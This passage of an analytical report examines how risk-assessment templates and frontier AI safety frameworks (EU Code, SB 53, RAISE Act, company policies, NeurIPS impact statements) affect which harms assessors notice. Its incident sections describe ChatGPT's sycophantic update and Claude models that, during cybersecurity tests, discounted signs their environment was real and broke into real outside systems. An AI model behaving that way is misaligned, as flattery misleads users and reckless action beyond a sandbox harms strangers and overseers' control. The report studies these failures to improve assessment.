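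The same laboratory, d.pia.lab, responded to the board's draft in 2026. It praised the draft's structure and focus on data subjects, but asked for them to be involved more systematically throughout the assessment. It also wants organisations to publish the results of their DPIAs and regulators to support public collections of them. That would also help researchers, who can hardly count omissions in unpublished assessments.

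### How assessments turn out in practice

In *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, Iwaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed 45 studies of how organisations carry out privacy impact assessments, a broader category that includes DPIAs. They found little evidence on whether the assessments work, and much of the research had weaknesses in its design. None of the DPIA evidence described here comes from a controlled comparison of assessors with and without a template, so it can't show whether any of these forms narrows the harms that assessors consider.

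The case studies can show how much other factors affect the result. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compared two American programmes that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. The State Department wanted them in passports, and the Department of Homeland Security wanted them in a system for tracking foreign visitors. The same law required both departments to assess the effects on privacy.

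Homeland Security dealt with privacy much more thoroughly than the State Department did. The State Department at first gave too little attention to the risk that strangers could read a passport's chip without the holder knowing, and it strengthened the passport's design after heavy public criticism. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference largely to Homeland Security's chief privacy officer, who had expertise and standing inside the department, and to closer outside scrutiny.

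Two programmes are too few to separate those causes, and the departments differed in many other ways. But they had the same legal duty and similar technology, so those factors can't explain why one did so much better. Having an expert who can join design meetings may matter more than the wording of the form.

### Snap's chatbot

In February 2023 Snap launched My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, for paying Snapchat users in the UK. It extended the chatbot to all UK users in April. That October the ICO announced a provisional finding that Snap's assessment before the launch had not adequately covered the risks of generative AI, particularly to children aged 13 to 17.

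Snap then revised its assessment. The ICO was satisfied that the company had reviewed the risks more thoroughly and put appropriate safeguards in place. It closed the investigation in May 2024, and the chatbot stayed on the app.

The regulators' nine signs of high risk already included innovative technology and vulnerable people, and the ICO's sample form has a question about children, so this was not a case of a form failing to anticipate a new technology. Like the health effects missing from American environmental statements, these subjects were listed but received too little analysis, which is a different failure from narrowing.

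It is just as hard to attribute the improvement to a form. By the time Snap revised its assessment, it had months of experience with users and faced a regulator threatening to act. Either could have led the company to look harder for risks, even with the same template.

### Seven kinds of privacy threat

LINDDUN is a privacy assessment method that gives assessors more guidance than a blank page but is less specific than a list of breaches. It is named after seven categories of threat: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. The analyst draws a diagram of how data move through a system, then considers which categories apply to each part.

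Only data disclosure resembles an ordinary leak. Non-repudiation means that somebody cannot plausibly deny having done something. It is usually an advantage in security because it stops a customer from disowning a payment, but it is a threat to the carers because the phone records would make it hard to deny attending a union meeting. Detecting also covers what someone can infer without reading any content. For example, an employer who learns only that a carer's phone is regularly at a cancer clinic might infer that the carer is ill.

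LINDDUN can therefore lead an analyst to harms that the three security threats would not bring to mind. As with the engineering methods, the harms an analyst finds depend on the categories and the diagram. LINDDUN has no separate category for discrimination, so the analyst might miss the lost shifts, and the villagers do not appear in a diagram of the carers' data.

A test of LINDDUN that counts missed threats would be informative only if the reference set included harms like these two. Experts who compiled the set from the seven categories would probably leave both out. Interviews with carers and villagers would produce a better set, but they would also bring in complaints unrelated to data, and somebody would have to decide which to include.

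## Which harms do frontier AI risk documents ask developers to consider?

A care company that tracks its carers' phones knows roughly what it will do with the data. The developer of a general-purpose AI model knows much less about how its model will be used, because customers may use it to write software, answer medical questions and plan holidays. Most developers respond by concentrating on a few possible catastrophes, such as biological attacks. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must also look for other serious risks, though they largely decide which ones count. California and New York don't require developers to look for these other risks.

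### The documents and who requires them

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, record risks in three main kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the company watches for and what it will do if a model has them. A model report or system card describes one new model and its test results. A risk report covers several models at once, and Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

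Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have done so. Governments have since added their own requirements:

- **EU.** The AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, though the Act still applies to it.
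- **California.** SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must publish a framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor signed it in December 2025, and then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law.

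### Finding risks under the EU Code

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A company cannot leave out any of these, even if it thinks the risk is irrelevant to its model.

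The company must also search for other risks, starting by compiling a list of candidates from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on listed examples, including major accidents, discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. It must also consider incidents and near misses involving similar models, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office.

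The company then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk. The chapter suggests 37 possible sources: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of a model's design or setting, such as its number of users. Finally, the company decides which candidates are systemic. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.

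The five types of risk work more like guidewords than a checklist, because "public health", for example, names a subject and leaves the assessor to think of the harm. How well this works will depend on who the assessors are and how long they spend on it. The chapter sets no minimum number of candidate risks. It suggests ways to gather information, from web searches to interviews with members of vulnerable groups, but lets companies choose among them.

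Once a company has identified a risk, it must write scenarios for it, test the model and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. But companies do this testing to understand a risk already on their list, so it might not reveal a harm in an unrelated area.

The company must also decide how much of each risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks it identifies, it can use different criteria if capability levels are unsuitable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the company repeats the process until every identified risk is acceptable, so a risk that nobody identified cannot delay a release.

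### Two American laws with one definition

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define "catastrophic risk" in the same way. The risk must be foreseeable, and the developer's model must contribute materially to the harm. The table shows the rest of the definition alongside the EU's list.

| | EU Code | California and New York |
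|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Enabling attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people | Not listed |
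| Acts that would be crimes if a person did them | Not listed separately | Murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight |
| Other harms | Company must look for them | Not covered |
| Minimum size | No fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |

The lists differ more than they appear to. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital network and directs it at every step. This is clearly a cyber risk under the EU Code if the attack is large and sophisticated enough, but it seems to fall outside the cyberattack category in the American definition because a human was supervising the model.

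The American definition has no catch-all category, and it explicitly excludes some harms. For example, developers need not count the risk from information a model gives out if people can already find it elsewhere in much the same form.

California's technology department must review the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers every year, but it need not review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law is a little more open to change, because from 2028 a state office must publish a yearly report that can recommend amendments to any part of it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's financial regulator also has broad power to make rules under the law. It probably could not use that power to rewrite the definition of catastrophic risk.

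### What the companies list

Companies choose the risk categories in their own frameworks. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. The Meta entry uses version 1.1, the version covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

| Framework | Main categories | Rule for adding one | Search for unlisted harms |
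|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | No fixed test | Must publish its criteria for choosing which risks to assess |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Must meet five criteria | Research categories for less settled risks |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Revises the framework as it identifies new risks | Assessments include "systematic risk identification" |
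| Meta, version 1.1, July 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Must meet four criteria | Threat-modelling exercises |

The EU's instruction to compile candidates from five types of risk is more specific than any of these commitments. Anthropic has to explain how it chooses risks, so a reader could object that the criteria are too narrow. But a company could explain its choice clearly without having looked far beyond its existing categories.

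OpenAI has the most explicit rule for new categories. As The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains, the danger from a capability must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The measurability requirement makes sense for a system built on tests, but it makes unfamiliar harms harder to include, because probably nobody has built a test for them yet. OpenAI can put such harms in a research category, where its staff study them without the full set of thresholds and safeguards.

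Experts also disagree about which harms belong on the lists. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework and dropped it in April 2025. Three months later, the EU Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory, including OpenAI, must assess. Google DeepMind included manipulation in the framework it published that September, although the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory.

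A company's categories can also differ between documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53 includes them, along with CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate governance framework for the Californian and EU rules, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. Someone who read only one of a company's documents could therefore wrongly conclude that the company had ignored a harm.

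### A ruined wheat harvest

Suppose most farming apps in a region run on the same AI model, which recommends the same variety of wheat to nearly everyone. A fungus that attacks this variety then destroys $2 billion of crops, although the model has not malfunctioned and each farmer received reasonable advice. Before the model's release, an employee of the developer wonders whether something like this could happen.

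Under the EU Code, the employee can add the crop failure to the list of candidate risks as a risk to society as a whole. The Code's examples include "economic security", but that is too general to clearly prompt someone to consider a crop failure, so the harm counts as unlisted.

The company then has to decide whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. It could argue that an older model, or even a government leaflet, might have given everyone the same advice. It could also argue that farmers rely so heavily on this model only because it is so capable. Both arguments are defensible, but the company has an obvious interest in the first.

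If the company accepts the second argument, and the risk also meets the other two conditions, it has to write a scenario, estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and include the results in its report to the AI Office. If it accepts the first argument, it drops the harvest from the assessment. It must still tell the AI Office how it looked for risks, but the rules on the report's contents do not expressly require it to name the possible risks it rejected. The AI Office might never learn that an employee had thought of the harvest, as can happen with environmental effects dropped at scoping.

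SB 53 excludes the crop failure at an earlier step. The loss is twice the law's $1 billion minimum, but ordinary farming advice does not involve a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime or a model escaping control. Thousands of recommendations over a planting season might not count as a "single incident" either. The company could discuss the risk voluntarily, but it does not have to assess it. It also would not have to report the crop failure afterwards, because the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" does not cover it.

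### The case for a short list

A company can define and test a threshold much more easily for a specific danger than for harm in general. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on a few days of test results and expert assessments. Without a cyber category, it would first have had to agree on what to test and which results would be unacceptable.

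Short lists also make companies easier to compare. California's legislators justified SB 53 partly by arguing that voluntary reporting was too inconsistent across developers. If one company wrote about biological weapons and another about crop failures, a reader could hardly tell which was more careful.

Specific commitments are also easier to enforce. A court can check whether a company ran the biological tests it promised, but would struggle to decide whether the company had thought hard enough about other harms. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one.

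As a further reason, Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It handles other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects. In June 2026, it also proposed a law that would require developers to test for "a defined set of catastrophic risks" in four categories (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic would have to obey such a law, so it has an interest in a short list, though that does not make its argument wrong.

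These fines might discourage companies from adding categories of harm. A developer that voluntarily included crop failures in its New York framework could face a penalty for handling them badly, which a competitor that never mentioned them would avoid. Nobody has shown that companies leave out harms because of this incentive, and the New York law is not yet in force.

### The case against

The lists broadly agree on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they were not developed independently, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that these are the worst dangers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, and these became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Companies now write new documents to match those laws. If the first few frameworks omitted a danger,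 the later ones could easily have omitted it too.

Some outside organisations assess whether companies look beyond their lists. SaferAI, a French non-profit, gives companies separate marks for covering known risks and for looking for unknown ones, for example through open-ended testing. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared five companies' frameworks with the EU Code. It noted that the Code's signatories must cover the four named risks and also follow a structured process to find others.

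Such assessments put some pressure on companies to search more widely for harms, and they help identify frameworks with no commitment to search at all. But a company can score well by promising workshops with outside experts, whether or not the experts think of anything new. The comparison also goes out of date quickly, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since the institute examined them.

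Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that current methods often rely on selective testing and on unwritten assumptions about which risks matter most. An assessor may therefore examine the most commonly cited hazards thoroughly without justifying that choice.

### Starting with the system

Their alternative adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers used in the Apollo space programme and still use for nuclear power plants. There, they work out which sequences of events could damage the reactor's core and estimate how likely each one is. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors start with what they call "aspects" of an AI system, because it has no pumps or valves to examine one by one. These aspects include the system's capabilities, its subject knowledge, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow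 it to do.

For each aspect, the assessor considers what harm could follow in different parts of society. The hazards the framework lists are illustrations, and the assessor is supposed to think of related ones. The assessor then traces how each harm could come about, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. In the wheat example, an assessor might start from the model's knowledge of farming and notice how many people would follow the same advice, or start from a failed harvest and ask how an AI model could have contributed.

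The EU Code's list of 37 sources of risk is rather similar, but companies only have to apply it to candidate risks they have already written down. Wisakanto and colleagues use their aspects to generate the candidates. The Code would allow companies to use its list in the same way.

A method this open loses some of the advantages of a short list. Assessors have no record of harvests ruined by AI advice, so they estimate likelihood and severity as broad ranges instead of single figures. Suppose they put the chance of the crop failure at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, and the loss at between $1 billion and $10 billion. The expected loss is then between $100,000 and $10 million a year. Two careful companies could reach opposite ends of that range for the same model, and a regulator would find it hard to say that either had broken a rule.

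## What happens to AI harms that no form listed?

In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS required authors to describe, in their own words, how their work might affect society. In 2021 it switched to a checklist. The main analyses of the two years don't show whether the switch narrowed the harms authors considered, because they measured different things and none compares the range of harms before and after. Smaller studies of AI forms have found that people readily take up the harms a form lists, but they offer little evidence about the harms it omits. Surprisingly, in two of the three actual incidents described below, the developer had already written the harm down.

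### Open statements, familiar harms

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The average statement was 169 words long. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10% of papers opted out, as the rules allowed, including a quarter of theory papers.

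Even an open question drew a narrow range of answers, which repeatedly raised privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. In a sample of 300 statements that Ashurst and colleagues cite, 24% discussed bias and 19% privacy, but only 10% discussed the environment and 6% labour.

The statement also had some structure, because the conference's template suggested four points to cover, and some authors followed them closely. Authors also had little reason to search hard for harms. Reviewers could not reject a paper because of its statement alone, and according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions went to the conference's ethics advisers. Most authors who answered a survey had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

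### After the checklist

The 2021 organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They made the separate statement optional, and the new checklist included a question on whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. The accompanying guidelines gave examples of such effects.

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found a discussion of societal impact in only 32.9% of that year's papers. In the 231 discussions they read closely, the same few harms recurred, such as misinformation and invasive surveillance, and the papers' authors often blamed a malicious user. Liu and colleagues suggest authors would find more harms by also asking what could go wrong when well-meaning people use the technology.

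The harms looked familiar in both years, which is weak evidence that the format mattered less than what machine learning researchers already know about. The two sets of statements differ in too many other ways for the evidence to be strong. Nearly everyone wrote a statement in 2020, while the third of authors who wrote one in 2021 were probably more interested in the subject or had more obvious harms to discuss. The 2020 question covered benefits as well as harms, and in 2021 reviewers gained the power to reject a paper on ethical grounds. A fairer comparison might take researchers who published in both years and sort their statements into the same categories of harm, though it still could not separate the effect of the checklist from that of the threat of rejection.

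Hawkins and Mittelstadt's *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, though on a narrower topic. It covers NeurIPS papers whose authors had paid people online to label or produce data. The 2021 checklist included questions about those workers' pay and about review by an ethics board. The share of papers that disclosed pay rose from 12% to 54%, while the share that mentioned an ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%.

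A checklist item can have a large effect or almost none. Authors can look up what they paid workers, but an ethics review has to happen before the research starts, and some of these projects may not have needed one. The questions about workers did not mention age, sex or other demographic details, and disclosure of these hardly changed either (4 of 34 papers in 2020 and 5 of 48 in 2021). These figures show no sign that the checklist narrowed what authors disclosed, but the numbers are very small, and reporting facts that authors already knew is different from imagining harms.

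Later versions of the impact statement required even less imagination. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, quotes a sentence that ICML, another large conference, offered to authors with little to say. It states that their work has many potential consequences, none of which they feel they must highlight. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the NeurIPS checklist for making ethics look like bureaucracy. Hullman, who worked on two studies of the statements, thinks authors should instead cite what critics have already written about similar technology. That would bring in outside expertise but do little to identify harms that no critic has noticed.

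One reader replied to Hullman with a better way to test whether the statements work, which was to require them for only a random half of the papers. If the conference gave some of the authors in that half a checklist and the rest an open question, it could also test whether the checklist narrows the harms they imagine.

### Three forms in a classroom

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) ran a small study comparing three existing forms, from Microsoft, the Canadian government and the US government's council of chief information officers. They put 38 students on a course about AI and society into teams of three or four, and had each team use one of the forms to assess an imaginary AI video-chat system. Half the teams assessed a system that interviews job applicants, and the other half assessed one that users could adapt to any purpose. Before and after filling in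 the form, each student listed the three issues that the product's developers should prioritize.

The forms clearly influenced the answers by prompting students to consider particular harms. Five students who used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their top three, and nobody who used the other forms did. Several students who used the American form began to worry about children.

After the exercise, some students also raised issues that nobody in the class had listed beforehand, such as job losses. Their average concern about this kind of AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5.

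This is encouraging for listed harms, but the study could not have detected narrowing. Students had only three spaces, so one who added stereotyping had to drop another issue, even if they still thought it important. No group worked without a form, and Johnson and Heidari did not run significance tests. A student might also have thought of job losses simply from discussing the product with teammates for most of an 80-minute class.

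Some students did notice gaps. One who used the Canadian form complained that it had no question about accessibility or about which groups the system might harm most. (The Canadian government has since added questions on accessibility.) But unlike the fault-tree researchers, Johnson and Heidari asked everyone about the form's limitations, which may have prompted people to look for omissions.

The students with the adaptable system had more trouble. The Canadian form had a section on the system's intended use, and one student said it seemed to be for people who both build a model and apply it. Developers of frontier models face the same difficulty.

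### Tools that suggest harms

Farsight is a program that suggests possible harms while a developer is writing instructions for an AI application. It shows news reports of related incidents, and a language model lists possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit or add to. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out some of the interactive features.

*Farsight* (2024) reports a test with 42 people. They spent ten minutes on their own listing harms from a feature that summarises emails. They then had up to 25 minutes to assess a different feature with one of three aids: Farsight, Farsight Lite, or a guide that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a list of 20 harm categories. Finally, they worked on their own again for ten minutes on a feature that summarises articles.

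| Aid used in the middle task (14 people each) | Average change in harms listed unaided |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Guide with 20 categories | −0.14 |

The increases for the two versions of Farsight were too large to attribute to chance. Practice alone probably does not explain them, because people who used the guide had the same practice and did not improve. But everyone used some aid, so the size of the practice effect is unknown. If practice alone would have added one harm, the guide lowered its users' count by about one. The researchers suspect that the guide tired people, because three participants listed noticeably fewer harms after using it.

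The interviews suggest that Farsight helped by shifting many participants from thinking about the feature in general terms to thinking about particular uses and people, including some they had not considered at all. One participant said they had moved from protecting the AI company to considering the people who would use the product. Thinking this way could help someone find harms that are on nobody's list, because they can consider how each new kind of user might be harmed.

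It is unclear whether it did so, because the researchers counted harms without separating those the aids had suggested from the rest. Seven raters also scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and none of the aids clearly changed the average scores. The raters agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, so these scores are weak evidence of quality. Sorting the study's 989 harms by whether they fit the guide's 20 categories would give a rough measure of narrowing without recruiting anyone new.

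Newer projects have focused more on generating suggestions than on testing how those suggestions affect people. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) used impacts reported in the press to get language models to produce new ones. Raters judged all 514 of GPT-4's outputs to be negative impacts, but that result does not show which impacts were missing. The project put environmental damage in its catch-all category because it was not prominent enough in the news coverage to have its own.

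*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) draws its categories from Reddit comments instead. Reddit's users tend to be young, male, American and well educated, and the researchers warn that their list probably underrepresents harms to older people, women and people who don't speak English. They also say that a team of labour economists or environmental scientists might have highlighted quite different harms. Sources like these can keep a list up to date, but only with harms that somebody has already noticed.

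### Harms that depend on the place

A longer list might leave out fewer harms. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) proposes 66 types of harm and reports that they cover every harm in a collection of more than 1,500 AI incidents. Khan and Prithula also checked the list against 16 works of science fiction.

That tests whether known incidents can be classified, though, and foreseeing harms is harder. One of the 66 types, "AI and Automation Harm", could cover nearly any incident once somebody knows what happened, but an assessor who reads it before a product's release may not think of any specific harm.

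In *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) similarly argue that general lists miss what a harm means in a particular setting, so people in that setting should rework the list in their own terms. They use schools as an example. Most lists include misinformation, which usually brings to mind false news and declining trust in institutions. But when an AI tutor gives pupils wrong explanations, the pupils may fail a course and then lose a place at a club or a job. Their relationship with the teacher may also suffer, and the teacher may take the blame for the software's mistake. Schools also have their own rules about privacy, because pupils accept more supervision than adults would but need room to make mistakes without a permanent record.

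The example is more persuasive about detail than about omission. Kennedy and Vargas Campos start from the general category and work towards specific harms, so "misinformation" served them rather well as a guideword. They added knowledge of schools. A developer's safety team with the same list but no teachers might well have considered only false news.

The paper reports no test of whether reworked lists lead people to find more harms, and it acknowledges that reworking them takes time and money. Some communities may also refuse to take part because researchers have treated them badly before. A developer whose model has thousands of uses could rework the lists for only a few of them, and would have to choose which ones before knowing where the harm was.

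### A chatbot that agreed too much

Incidents show which harms reached people. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, but also endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI had published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* that same month. The framework covers only severe dangers, so sycophancy was outside its purpose. But OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

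According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it. The new version did well on the existing tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

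So this harm was listed but underrated. As in the audit experiments, reassuring results outweighed a vague but correct worry. Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It did not change the main categories of the *Preparedness Framework*.

### Tests that reached real systems

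Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents only partly to the misconfiguration. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did.

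These incidents are the hardest to classify. An assessor could file them under misaligned AI, cyberattacks or loss of control, which Anthropic's two frameworks cover between them. But those categories focus on what a model might do once people are using it, or what an attacker might do with it. None of them clearly prompts an assessor to consider whether the safety test itself could injure a stranger. So the frameworks listed the general danger, but probably not this route to it.

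Hazard analysts have the same blind spot about their own tools. A new heading in a risk policy would probably help less than checking that a test network is really closed and testing whether a model stops when it encounters signs that its target is real.

### Sexualised images from Grok

In late December 2025 and January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. They often posted the results publicly, where the people pictured could see them.

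xAI's risk framework from August 2025 dealt mainly with malicious use, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and with loss of control. Images like these fell outside its purpose. Yet xAI's rules for users already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which mentions child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent among its examples of harms to consider.

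The company didn't need unusual imagination to foresee this harm, which was listed in at least two places, but the protection against it failed. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. As with ChatGPT, the response concerned the product and not the categories in the risk framework.

| Incident | In the framework for severe risks | In other documents |
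|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic ChatGPT | Outside its purpose | Listed but underrated |
| Claude in real systems | Danger listed, route probably unlisted | Danger listed, route probably unlisted |
| Sexualised images from Grok | Outside its purpose | Listed but underrated |

### Would a blank page have caught them?

The frameworks for severe risks may have drawn staff and testing towards weapons and cyberattacks and away from flattery and fake images, but these incidents can't establish that, because nobody knows what the same teams would have tested without a framework. Either company could have made the same mistake with no form. OpenAI wanted a model that people liked, and its users did like the sycophantic one at first. X gained attention from a popular image tool. Hindsight and selection also distort the evidence from these cases, as they do with industrial accidents.

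The ChatGPT case comes closest to showing an effect of structure, since a few testers' informal impressions were right and the formal measures were wrong. But the measures did not stop the testers from worrying about something they could not quite name. The decision-makers gave that worry too little weight.

Better evidence would have to be recorded before the harm occurred. If developers kept a record of every risk their staff proposed, including the ones they rejected, an investigator could check after an incident whether anyone had raised the risk. For the four Claude incidents, such a record might show whether anyone had asked what would happen if the simulation turned out to be connected to the internet.

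## Which changes to a form make unlisted harms easier to find?

A record of rejected risks would show what a developer's staff had thought of, but it would not help them think of more. Researchers have tested several changes that might help, mostly outside AI. Assessors can list harms before they see any categories, work from very general prompts, imagine that the project has already failed, or pool lists they made separately. In nearly all the tests, researchers counted everything people found, without separating what a form would have listed from what it would have left out. One experiment with engineers and programme managers comes closest to separating the two. The easiest change with reasonable evidence behind it is to tell assessors, after their first attempt, that they have probably missed about half of what matters.

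### Listing harms before seeing the categories

An assessor can list harms on a blank page before opening the form. Bond and colleagues tried something similar with 20 doctoral students who were choosing a dissertation topic. The students listed an average of 7.25 objectives on blank lines. They then saw five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating", and added an average of 4.5 more. When they compared their lists with a master list, the second attempt had increased the number of relevant objectives they had thought of by about 30%.

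The MBA students who had headings from the start missed as many objectives as those with a blank page, so headings may work better after people have made their own list. But all the doctoral students got the headings second, and a second attempt alone might have helped them. In a larger experiment that separates these two explanations, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six requests for more.

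| Request after the first list | Average number added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Told that first lists usually miss over half; add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Same message; add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Same message; add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Same message; add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Same message; add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

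The message accounted for most of the difference. Adding headings to the message produced about 0.8 of an objective more, which could easily be chance. The top row should worry anyone who designs forms, because four in five students added nothing when given much the same question as in an ordinary catch-all field.

These figures count what students wrote down, so some additions may have repeated earlier items in other words. Nobody seems to have given the same headings to one group before a free list and to another group after it, which would settle the question of order. The case for starting with a blank page therefore rests on indirect evidence, which is the harm that examples did when students saw them first and the gains from a second attempt.

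A blank page also introduces bias, because people tend to stay within one kind of idea. In one of the earlier studies, 62 students thought of 2.60 objectives on average in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. An even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36. So the categories are still useful once the free list is finished.

Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, found the same need outside the classroom. They surveyed 71 people with a stake in five decisions about wastewater systems in Switzerland. People named an average of 3.3 objectives in 2.9 categories when working unaided, and had 12 in 5.3 categories with a master list. Neither category headings nor a task in which people took another perspective made a substantial difference. Haag and colleagues recommend brainstorming followed by a master list, which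 is cheap because it works online without a facilitator. But the 12 include objectives that people took from the list, so the result doesn't show whether anyone thought of more unlisted ones.

### Ten kinds of energy

Construction crews have tested a set of prompts much broader than those on most forms. The prompts are based on the idea that every physical injury involves a release of energy, so workers look for hazards by going through ten energy sources: gravity, motion, mechanical, electrical, pressure, temperature, chemical, biological, radiation and sound. "Gravity" might remind them of a loose tool on a scaffold or an open trench.

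The Construction Industry Institute's *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition* reports field tests of three tools built on these prompts. The tools were a guide for scoring the quality of a crew's pre-job safety meetings, a virtual building site where workers hunted for hazards, and a magnetic board on which they posted hazards by energy source. Six crews tested each tool. Before each four-hour period of work, researchers noted which hazards the crew named. Two safety managers and a researcher then watched the work and recorded the hazards the crew met. Crews on the same site received the tool at different times, so any site-wide improvement would also have appeared in crews that did not yet have the tool.

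| Average share of hazards named before work | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting guide | 39% | 64% |
| Virtual site | 44% | 74% |
| Hazard board | 52% | 76% |

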